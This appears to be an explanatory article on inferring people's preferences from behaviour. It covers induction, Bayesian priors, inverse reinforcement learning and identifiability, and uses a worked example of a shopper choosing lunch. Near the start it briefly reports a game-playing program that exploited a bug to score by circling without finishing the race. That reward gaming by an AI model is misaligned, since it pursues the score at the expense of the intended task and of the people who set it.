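# Inferring a Person's Preferences from Observed Behaviour with Induction and Bayesian Priors

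## What does it mean to infer someone's preferences from what they do?

Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour means working out what the person wants from what they do. People routinely do this with friends and strangers. Economists do it with purchase records, and since about 2000 computer scientists have written programs that do it with recordings of people driving cars, walking through crowds or flying model helicopters.

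Computer scientists took up the problem partly because goals are hard to write down. A program that learns by trial and error needs a score to aim at, and a slightly wrong score can produce absurd behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course. A person's wants are much harder to write down than the aim of a boat race, and one alternative is to have a system infer them by watching the person. However, the system can observe only behaviour, which depends on the person's beliefs, habits and mistakes as well as their wants.

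### The shopper and her lunch

A shopper buys lunch at the same counter every working day. The counter offers a doughnut and a salad at the same price, and she has bought the doughnut twenty days in a row. Most people would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "she prefers X to Y". This differs from the claim that doughnuts are better than salads, which is not about her.

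To calculate with preferences, researchers write them as a reward function (economists call it a utility function), which gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. The shopper's reward function might give 3 to the doughnut and 1 to the salad. Her policy is what she does, or would do, in every situation, including when the doughnuts have run out or her doctor is watching. Twenty lunches show only a small part of it. The planner is whatever turns her reward function into her policy. An ideal planner would always pick the option with the highest number, but a human planner includes forgetting things, holding false beliefs, looking only a little way ahead and giving in to temptation.

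Armstrong and Mindermann write the relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the resulting policy. A pair (p, R) that yields the policy is a decomposition of it. The shopper's lunches fit several decompositions. Perhaps she likes doughnuts best and picks what she likes. Perhaps she would much rather eat salad for her health, but cannot resist the smell of frying at noon. Or perhaps she wants the salad but wrongly believes that it contains nuts, to which she is allergic. In all three cases she would choose a doughnut on all twenty days, but a friend who wanted to help her would do something different in each.

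### Why induction needs a starting point

Inferring her preferences from twenty lunches is an induction, which means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general hypothesis that covers both. In the eighteenth century, David Hume gave the example of inferring that the next loaf of bread will nourish us because similar-looking loaves always have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument that nothing justifies this kind of inference. It assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because the world could change its course without contradiction, and any argument from experience would already rely on it.

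So we need some assumption before we see the data, and a small count shows how much depends on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Three mornings have eight possible histories. If a method is a rule that fixes the guess after every possible run of earlier mornings, there are 128 possible methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, "expect more of the same" and "expect a change" therefore do equally well, and neither beats flipping a coin. The same count holds for three lunches at the shopper's counter.

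Giving all eight histories the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. For this reason, Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, which some writers have drawn from results of this kind, that all methods of learning are equally unjustified. They still accept the weaker point that any fixed procedure that goes from data alone to conclusions must favour some hypotheses over others before the data arrive.

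Bayesian reasoning makes this favouring explicit. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be a poor guess. If a television company were paying the shopper to eat doughnuts, she would almost certainly buy one, but that hypothesis has a low prior because few people have such an arrangement. When two hypotheses give the same probability to what she did, the evidence does not change the odds between them.

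Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, is a popular source of priors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes it as choosing the simplest theory consistent with the data, and holds that everyone, including scientists, relies on it whether they admit it or not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that machine learning researchers take some mathematical property of a function, such as smoothness or a short description, and call it simplicity, which makes a substantive assumption about which models are good look like a general principle of reasoning. The length of a description also depends on the language used, so the choice of language is part of the assumption. The razor can still be useful, but a preference for simplicity is one prior among others and must be justified in each subject, including the study of people's preferences.

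### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists came to infer preferences from choices through a dispute about measurement. Nineteenth-century economists had explained purchases by the pleasure that goods bring, which nobody could observe. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes how economists in the 1930s and 1940s stopped trying to quantify pleasure and kept only rankings of better and worse. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. If she can still afford her old basket of goods after the change but buys a different one, she reveals that the new basket is at least as good to her as the old.

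The approach became known as revealed preference. According to Hands, its versions share the idea that choices should be consistent: someone who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is not. People break this rule for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices look inconsistent to anyone who records only "apple" and "nothing", though she knows what she wants. Choices also depend on beliefs. An applicant's choice of university course depends on what they think it will lead to, so the choice alone does not show what they value. Samuelson wanted to do away with the mental side of preference, but economists have largely not followed him, and he may later have changed his mind.

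In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in the way that most AI research on it now does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describes the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour. The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a reward. In the inverse problem, everything except the reward is given. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but still found that many reward functions fit any given policy. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every choice equally good. They suggested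 choosing a reward function that makes the difference in reward between the observed policy and the alternatives as large as possible, and called this a heuristic.

Economists had meanwhile built models for choices that unfold over time, such as when to replace a car. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that researchers in the two fields independently arrived at very similar mathematics. Both groups assume a hidden quantity behind people's choices and try to estimate it, which is a long way from Samuelson's 1938 programme of doing without one.

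### Why not simply copy the person?

A system could instead imitate the person without inferring their preferences. Imitation learning uses pairs of situations and actions to learn to produce the same action in the same situation, so a program that copied the shopper would order doughnuts. It doesn't need to assume that the actions were good.

The method runs into difficulty when circumstances change. If the shopper travels to a city where nobody sells doughnuts, a record of her lunches doesn't show what she would buy there, but a reward function that describes how much she cares about sweetness, price and speed can rank food she has never seen. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) makes the same point with a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make a learned policy useless, but the driver's wish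 for speed and safety stays the same. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

Rawat and Rust give an example from public policy. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not learn from past data what a lower one would do. They therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences from how they behaved under the high tax, and computed how the same people would behave under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

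The other reason for inferring a reward function is to do better than the person. A program that only copies a mediocre chess player will play at a mediocre level, but one that infers that the player is trying to win can look for stronger moves. Arora and Doshi describe researchers who inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Engineers have also fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. Rawat and Rust report that the model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and say they know of no larger published application.

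These gains depend on an assumption about which parts of the person's behaviour were mistakes. A system needs this assumption to improve on the behaviour, but not to imitate it.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose a learner driver stalls at the same traffic light every morning. The hypothesis that she wants to stall and is good at getting what she wants fits the record perfectly. People reject it because a person who fails at something need not have wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same objection to economists who take revealed preference too far. They call a decomposition of behaviour into preferences and rationality reasonable if it is "compatible with human judgements about rationality". They admit that this is not a formal definition, and remark that anyone who had one would probably have solved the problem already. People dispute what gives such judgements their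 authority, but inferring preferences plainly requires some standard beyond fit with the observed behaviour.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, accept that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has revealed a genuine preference. They do not extend this to a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice probably reflects some confusion about risk as well as her preferences. At four companies they discuss, 25 to 43 per cent of new staff were in the pension plan after six months when they had to fill in a form to join, compared with 86 to 96 per cent when they were enrolled unless they filled in a form to leave. Changing the default is unlikely to have altered what so many people wanted for their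 old age.

The shopper's choices may not even be consistent. The following example adapts one about investment from Beshears and colleagues. Suppose eating the salad reduces her enjoyment by 4 units and adds 6 units of well-being a little later, and she gives anything that isn't immediate half weight. On Sunday, planning Wednesday's lunch, she values the salad at −2 + 3 = +1 and decides to have it. At the counter on Wednesday, she values it at −4 + 3 = −1 and buys the doughnut. Her plan and her purchase reveal different preferences, and deciding which is hers requires an assumption about what matters.

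### Predicting, explaining and serving

The owner of the lunch counter needs to know how many doughnuts to fry, so any decomposition that predicts the shopper's purchases is good enough, even one that nobody believes. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes a strictly behaviourist reading of preferences, in which an estimated value function is just a regularity for predicting choices, like a formula for the path of a falling leaf. That reading is enough for a developer who wants to know which features will sell a fitness app.

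Explaining a person's choices requires more than describing them, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a household that saves little. It may care little about the future and have a good idea of its coming medical bills, or it may care a good deal about the future but not know how large the bills will be. Either explanation is consistent with the same bank balance today. Further observation can sometimes help, since an observer who told the household about the bills might learn from its response which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the extreme case of an observer who already knows the person's entire policy and can predict every reaction. This observer can learn nothing more by watching, but still has to find a planner and a reward function that explain the policy.

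To serve the shopper, a system has to decide what counts as good for her. If she likes doughnuts, the system should bring her one, but it doesn't need to want doughnuts itself. If she resolved on Sunday to eat salad, whether it should still bring the doughnut depends on her interests. Economists used to settle such questions by assuming that people's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant context and revealed in choice, and by treating those preferences as the measure of welfare. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes this as the consensus before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s. Behavioural research then found systematic patterns in real choices that violated those conditions and had no plausible bearing on anyone's welfare.

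One remedy that Beshears and colleagues discuss is to estimate the parameters of a behavioural model, including its biases, from data, and then use a separate set of axioms to decide which parameters deserve respect. An economist might estimate both a saver's caution about risk and her impatience, but count only the caution when recommending a pension. More data would sharpen both estimates, but would not justify disregarding the impatience. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumption for this kind of premise about what a person values or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

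## How does Bayes' rule turn choices into beliefs about preferences?

A Bayesian observer has to assume a prior over the person's possible reward functions and a rule that links a reward function to choices. The rest is calculation, which is short enough to do by hand for the shopper and her lunch. For a person who moves through many situations, it needs approximations that researchers are still improving.

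### From a reward function to a choice

The observer starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which is a reward function R that the person might have. To treat a choice as evidence, the observer needs to know how probable that choice would be under each hypothesis. The reward of the action itself is not enough for this, because people also care about what their actions lead to. Researchers therefore use a quantity written Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in situation s with its later consequences included:

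Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value of the next situation is the reward the person can expect from then on if they choose as well as possible. Suppose the shopper gets 3 units from a doughnut and 1 from a salad, but a drowsy afternoon worth −2 follows the doughnut. With γ = 0.9, the doughnut's Q is 3 + 0.9 × (−2) = 1.2. If an ordinary afternoon worth 0 follows the salad, its Q is 1. She enjoys the doughnut much more than the salad but has only slightly more reason to choose it.

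An ideal planner would pick the action with the highest Q every time, so a single salad would rule out every reward function on which the doughnut is better. Most researchers instead assume noisily rational choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β is the rationality parameter. With two options, only the difference between their Q values matters. At β = 1, the shopper picks an option that is better by 2 units 88 per cent of the time. If it is better by only 0.2 units, as on the drowsy afternoon, she picks it 55 per cent of the time. She therefore makes large mistakes less often than small ones. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to an ideal planner. Because β multiplies Q, we cannot tell from her choices alone whether she is careful and has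 mild preferences or is careless and has strong ones.

### Three lunches

Suppose the observer considers three hypotheses: the shopper values a doughnut 2 units more than a salad (+2), values them equally (0), or values the salad 2 units more (−2). Having seen her carrying a gym bag, the observer starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If lunch has no later consequences and β is 1, the probability that she buys a doughnut is 0.88 under the first hypothesis, 0.5 under the second and 0.12 under the third.

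After she buys a doughnut, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.176, 0.150 and 0.060, which add up to 0.386. Dividing each product by this sum gives posteriors of about 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the same rule for any finite list of mutually exclusive hypotheses whose probabilities sum to one.

If she also buys a doughnut on each of the next two days, the observer multiplies by the same likelihoods each time and reaches probabilities of 0.78, 0.21 and 0.005. The table compares this observer with another who never saw the gym bag and starts with a flat prior.

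| Doughnuts bought | Gym-bag prior: +2 | 0 | −2 | Flat prior: +2 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |

The observers disagree at the start, but the prior "washes out" and they almost agree after ten lunches. Each doughnut choice multiplies both observers' odds of +2 against −2 by about 7.4. The gym-bag observer's odds start 2.5 times less favourable to +2 and stay 2.5 times less favourable throughout. But after three lunches the evidence has multiplied both observers' odds by about 400, so a factor of 2.5 hardly matters.

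### When the prior washes out

A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Two observers can therefore disagree forever if one has ruled out a hypothesis that the other considers possible. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes the general result that two Bayesians can be certain in advance that their posteriors will merge as they share more evidence, provided that their priors give probability zero to the same events.

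Observing more lunches also cannot separate the +2 hypothesis from a rival that predicts the same purchases, such as that she wants salad but gives in to the smell of frying. The observers also need to agree on how preferences lead to choices. Someone who believes that she takes whatever is nearest the till (β = 0) learns nothing about her tastes from her purchases. The calculation also treats each lunch as a separate piece of evidence. If she made up her mind on the first day and has ordered from habit since, twenty doughnuts provide little more evidence than one.

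Observers can agree and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a theorem on which, as evidence accumulates, the posteriors of false hypotheses very probably approach 0 and that of a true one may approach 1. But if every hypothesis considered is false, the one that fits the evidence best can still take almost all the probability. After twenty doughnuts in a row, the +2 hypothesis has a posterior above 0.9999 with either prior. Yet it gives that run a probability of only 8 per cent, because someone who buys a doughnut 88 per cent of the time should have bought two or three salads. Neither observer considered a difference of 4 units, which would give the run a probability of 70 per cent.

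### Choosing for her

Suppose the gym-bag observer has to order the shopper's lunch. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value under the posterior. Before the shopper has bought anything, the doughnut's expected advantage over the salad is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6, so the observer should order the salad. After she buys one doughnut, the expected advantage is about +0.6, so the observer should order the doughnut.

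The observer can use the same numbers to calculate the value of asking her. At the start, there is a 0.2 chance that the salad is 2 units worse than the best choice, so a truthful answer is worth 0.4 units on average. After one doughnut it is worth 0.31, and after three only 0.01. If the question causes her 0.1 units of annoyance, it is worth asking before or after the first lunch, but not after the third.

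An observer who kept only the most probable hypothesis could not calculate this expected value, and would sometimes choose badly. Suppose that a guest would enjoy a peanut biscuit (+2) with probability 0.95, but is allergic to peanuts (−100) with probability 0.05. The observer would assume that the guest has no allergy and offer the biscuit, even though the expected value of offering it is −3.1.

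### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied this reasoning to the sequential problem Ng and Russell had formulated. In one of their examples, a person keeps choosing an action that leads at random to one of three places. Any of the three could be what attracts the person, so the sensible answer is a probability distribution over reward functions.

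Their method starts from a record of situations and the actions the person took in them. They assume the person tries to maximise total reward, is not experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout. The probability of the whole record is then the product of the noisily rational probabilities of the separate actions. Unlike Ng and Russell, they do not need to know the person's complete policy or assume that the person never errs.

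Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors, each a different guess about what people are like. For an observer who has no idea what the person prefers, they suggest a uniform prior, under which each situation's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lowest and a highest value. This prior describes someone with strong feelings about most things, even though it sounds neutral, because half of all situations would have a reward, good or bad, of more than half the maximum size.

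"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recommends a Gaussian or a Laplace prior when most situations have negligible rewards. Both are centred on zero and describe a person who is indifferent to most of what happens. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it suits someone who cares a great deal about a few things. For planning problems, the paper proposes a Beta distribution with peaks at the low and high ends, which describes a person with a goal, such as a traveller who wants to reach the station and gets nothing from the streets on the way. However, this distribution is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones. An asymmetric version would better fit the paper's description of a few goals among many unrewarding situations.

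All these priors treat the rewards of different situations as independent, so knowing that the shopper loves jam doughnuts would not help predict whether she likes custard ones. Ramachandran and Amir dropped this assumption in a test on adventure games, where a player explores a dungeon for treasure. Situations in these games that differ in one detail often have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir used an Ising prior, from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of neighbouring situations, and it recovered the rewards significantly better than the uninformed priors. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses a related assumption, that people's preferences vary smoothly between similar outcomes, so that the system can learn from fewer answers. It infers both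 the rewards and how sharply people choose, which β describes.

Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm relies on an implicit prior. If the person's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. Using it therefore amounts to assuming that people care about only a few things, though Ng and Russell presented their criterion as a heuristic.

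With three hypotheses, the observer can add up the products of prior and likelihood, but with 100 situations and ten possible rewards for each, the sum has 10^100 terms. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their program starts from a random reward function, changes it slightly, and compares prior times likelihood before and after. It always accepts a change that raises the product. If a change lowers the product to a third of its previous value, the program accepts it one time in three. This rule uses only the ratio of the two products, so the program never has to compute the sum. In the long run it visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so the average of those it has visited estimates the posterior mean.

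A system needs that average to decide how to act. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward function also has the highest expected value over the posterior. The lunch order is the simplest case. The result applies when the system must choose a policy now. If it can still ask questions, it may do better by asking first.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports tests of its method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations. Two kinds of program stood in for the person, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies based on its estimates lost less value. This is encouraging because neither program's errors followed the noisily rational formula that the method assumes. However, the tests involved no human behaviour.

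### Mistakes or unseen reasons

Suppose the shopper, who prefers doughnuts by 2 units, buys a salad one day. The formula gives this choice a probability of 12 per cent but does not explain why she made it. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a mistake, meaning that by her own preferences she would have been better off with a doughnut.

Economists had already derived the noisily rational formula by assuming that the person makes no mistakes. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices to choices that unfold over time. In Rust's model, the person always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The term ε(a) is a preference shock, which the person knows about and the researcher does not. For example, the doughnuts may have looked stale that day, or she may have eaten a large breakfast. Rawat and Rust show that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution,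 a lopsided bell curve with spread σ, the researcher will see her choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). This is the noisily rational formula with β = 1/σ. They call the Gumbel assumption restrictive. Its main advantage is convenience, because other natural choices, such as the normal distribution, give no simple formula.

A system that serves the shopper would act differently under the two readings. It should have brought her a doughnut if the salad was a slip, but left her alone if she had a reason for choosing it. Both readings give the same probabilities, so a record of single choices at the counter cannot show which is correct. Rawat and Rust also mention a model by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which the same formula describes someone who has to make an effort to learn about the options. In that model, the salad might be a mistake, but one that it was reasonable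 for her to risk.

The models can predict different behaviour when one choice leads to another. Suppose the shopper chooses between two cafés, one serving a single dish and the other serving two, and each of the three dishes is worth 1 unit to her. Take β = 1 and ignore discounting. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the cafés have the same Q, so she goes to each half the time and eats the single dish twice as often as either of the others. In Rust's model, the larger menu is worth 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, because she can pick whichever dish she prefers that day. She goes there two-thirds of the time and eats all three dishes equally often.

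Rawat and Rust use the term "label bias" for the extra weight on paths with few branches. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and refined in 2010, avoids this bias by valuing future choices as Rust does. A record of which cafés people visit could in principle show which model fits better. Both models treat the noise as patternless, although people's mistakes often follow a pattern.

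### Faster ways to compute the posterior

Sampling reward functions is slow because the program must solve a planning problem to find Q for each new candidate, perhaps thousands of times in one run. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reversed the calculation. Their program, ValueWalk, proposes Q values and works out which rewards would produce them, which is much easier. In the example of the drowsy afternoon, a Q of 1.2 and a next situation worth −2 imply a reward of 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3. The program then applies the prior to the rewards and the likelihood to the Q values. It also uses the full denominator of the noisily rational formula, which Ramachandran and Amir had shortened to a constant. The denominator depends on the reward function, and without it any purchase would count as evidence that the shopper values everything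 highly.

Even this kind of sampling struggles with large problems. Variational methods instead take a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjust the parameters until the result is as close to the posterior as that family allows. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the usual objective, which balances fit to the person's behaviour against closeness to the prior. These methods are fast, but the fitted distribution can be far too confident. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried a variational method for deciding which behaviour to observe next, but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable and went back to sampling.

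Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a distribution over Q values instead of a single estimate. They tested the method, QVIRL, on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, about as often as ValueWalk's did. The intervals of AVRIL, an earlier variational method, contained it only 52 per cent of the time.

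The false confidence hurt performance. Policies built on the average reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible. QVIRL was also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. It learned to play the video games Pong and Space Invaders about as well as a leading imitation method.

The demonstrators in the grid and video-game tests were programs that followed the noisily rational formula, so the results show that the approximation is accurate when the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is correct. They don't show how often the intervals would contain the truth about a human's preferences. In the grids, five demonstrations of five steps can cover at most 25 of the 64 squares, so beliefs about the rest still depend heavily on the prior after all five.

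Other work deals with records from several people. If half the customers at the lunch counter love doughnuts and the other half love salad, a single reward function fitted to all of them will describe neither group. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process prior, which does not fix the number of types of person in advance. Each record either joins an existing type or starts a new one. A record is more likely to join a type that already has many records and whose reward function explains it well.

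In one test, simulated people moved around grids of coloured objects. The program perfectly sorted 20 records into those of people who sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and those of people who did the reverse. With three types of people, the match with the true groups fell to between 0.48 and 0.58 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One grid contained no blue objects, so people who liked blue and disliked red could show only their dislike of red there.

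Sorting people into the correct types is also easier than finding out what they want. Even in the test with two types, the inferred reward weights were on average 1.36 away from the true ones. On Katupilla and Lakshminath's measure, 0 is a perfect match and two unrelated sets of weights would be about 1.41 apart.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

The Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences is far larger than any of these experiments, but it estimates a single reward function rather than a posterior distribution over reward functions. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) treats each road segment as a situation and each turn as an action. Every segment has a penalty for whatever travellers dislike about it, such as delay, distance or a poor surface. The program adjusts the penalties until the routes it predicts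 resemble the 110 million trips in its training data. Because the penalties do not depend on where a trip ends, the same estimates can be used for any destination.

Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments. A penalty pulls these adjustments towards zero, which is mathematically equivalent to a Laplace prior under which most roads need no adjustment. This is a version of Ramachandran and Amir's sparse prior.

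Route quality here means how often the model's best route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The reported improvement over a hand-tuned formula based mainly on travel time was 16 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from about 43 to 50 per cent of trips. This is a large gain in prediction, but it does not show that travellers were happier with the new routes. The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation, so some of them may have taken a road because the app suggested it.

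Barnes and colleagues compared methods in nine metropolitan areas and found that the assumption about how drivers plan made little difference to the share of driving routes matched. Their best method matched 50.3 per cent, and a Bayesian version that kept only the most probable reward function matched 49.9 per cent. The best method assumes that drivers weigh all possible paths over the next ten steps and then follow the best route from there. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar mixed way.

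In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model accounted for this by learning a large positive reward for the gated segment. Presumably the gate didn't attract drivers, and they just knew it was open. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want. Here, the false reward made the predicted routes more accurate because it compensated for the map's error.

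## How much do observed choices leave undecided?

The Google Maps model predicted routes in Nottingham better when it included a false reward for passing through a gate, and more trips along the same road would only have reinforced the error. To see which errors more data could correct, researchers ask what an observer with unlimited data could learn. They call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. An observer who knows the person's planner can come close to this, because most of the remaining ambiguity either makes no difference or can be resolved by watching the person in new circumstances. Without any knowledge of the planner, however, the observer cannot rule out any reward function.

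### Units and zero points

Suppose the shopper always picks the option that is best for her, and the observer knows this. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide what her choices leave undecided into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability concerns only how the observer writes down the reward function. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the observer has watched her, but to different behaviour in some other environment.

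Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change which policy is best. Amin and Singh give the example of four situations with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which describe the same preferences. A system that served the person would act the same way with either list, so this ambiguity is harmless.

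The added constant does matter if the person can affect how long something lasts. If each minute in a queue is worth −1 unit to the shopper, she wants to leave as soon as she can. If 2 units are added to every minute, each minute in the queue is worth +1, and she would want to queue all day. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by considering a process that never ends.

The all-zero reward function that Ng and Russell noticed is harder to rule out, because it fits anything an ideal chooser does, in any number of environments. Amin and Singh point out that no method can be guaranteed to recognise a person who cares about nothing, since she might act exactly like someone who loves doughnuts. They therefore require a method to find the right reward function only when the person cares about something.

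An observer learns more from a person who makes mistakes than from an ideal chooser. A noisily rational shopper who cared about nothing would pick at random and would buy twenty doughnuts in a row about once in a million tries, so such a run is strong evidence against indifference. The observer can also infer how strong her preferences are from how often she buys the doughnut. An ideal chooser buys it every day whether it is better by 0.2 units or by 2, but at β = 1 a noisily rational one buys it 55 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.2 and 88 per cent if it is better by 2. The observer can infer the strength of her preferences this way only if β is known.

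### The doughnut and the afternoon after it

Even if we know β, we can infer only differences in Q from the choice probabilities, and Q includes the later consequences of an action. Suppose the shopper buys the doughnut 55 per cent of the time, so its Q is 0.2 higher than the salad's. She may enjoy it 2 units more than the salad but dislike the drowsy afternoon that follows. Or she may enjoy it 0.2 units more and not mind the drowsiness. If the counter served free coffee that prevented the drowsiness, she would buy the doughnut 88 per cent of the time in the first case and still 55 per cent in the second.

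Rawat and Rust mention an estimator that always gives the second kind of answer. It sets each action's reward to the logarithm of that action's probability. This fits any noisily rational policy perfectly, but it makes every situation equally valuable, so the person never has a reason to think ahead.

In 1999 Ng and colleagues published a general rule for changing rewards without changing behaviour, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It uses a potential function Φ, which gives each situation any number one likes. If the person moves from situation s to situation s′ by action a, the new reward is

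R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains the potential of each situation on arriving and loses it on leaving. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, leaving only the potential of the starting point, which no choice can affect. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, only such changes and multiplying rewards by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve which policy is best.

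Suppose the shopper can be in the office, in the park or at the lunch counter. The office's left door leads to the park, from which she can walk on to the counter, and the right door leads straight to the counter. Her only reward is 10 units for eating. With γ = 0.9, the right door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the left door is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Now let the park have a potential of 5 and the other two situations a potential of 0.

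| Situation and action | Leads to | True reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, left door | park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Office, right door | counter | 0 | 0 |
| Park, walk on | counter | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Counter, eat | end of lunch | 10 | 10 |

With the reshaped rewards, the left door is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5 + 9) = 8.1, as before. Both reward functions predict the same walks to lunch, but under the reshaped one she seems to love entering the park and hate leaving it.

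Suppose that building work then turns the passage behind the left door into a loop back to the office. The shopper would take the right door and have lunch. But a system that had recorded 4.5 units as her reward for using the left door would predict that she goes round the loop for ever, since 4.5 units each time add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. The system is wrong because it attached the extra reward to the door. If it had attached that reward to the move from the office to the park, the loop would give no reward and the prediction would be correct. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions that imply the same choices in one environment can imply different ones once actions lead somewhere else.

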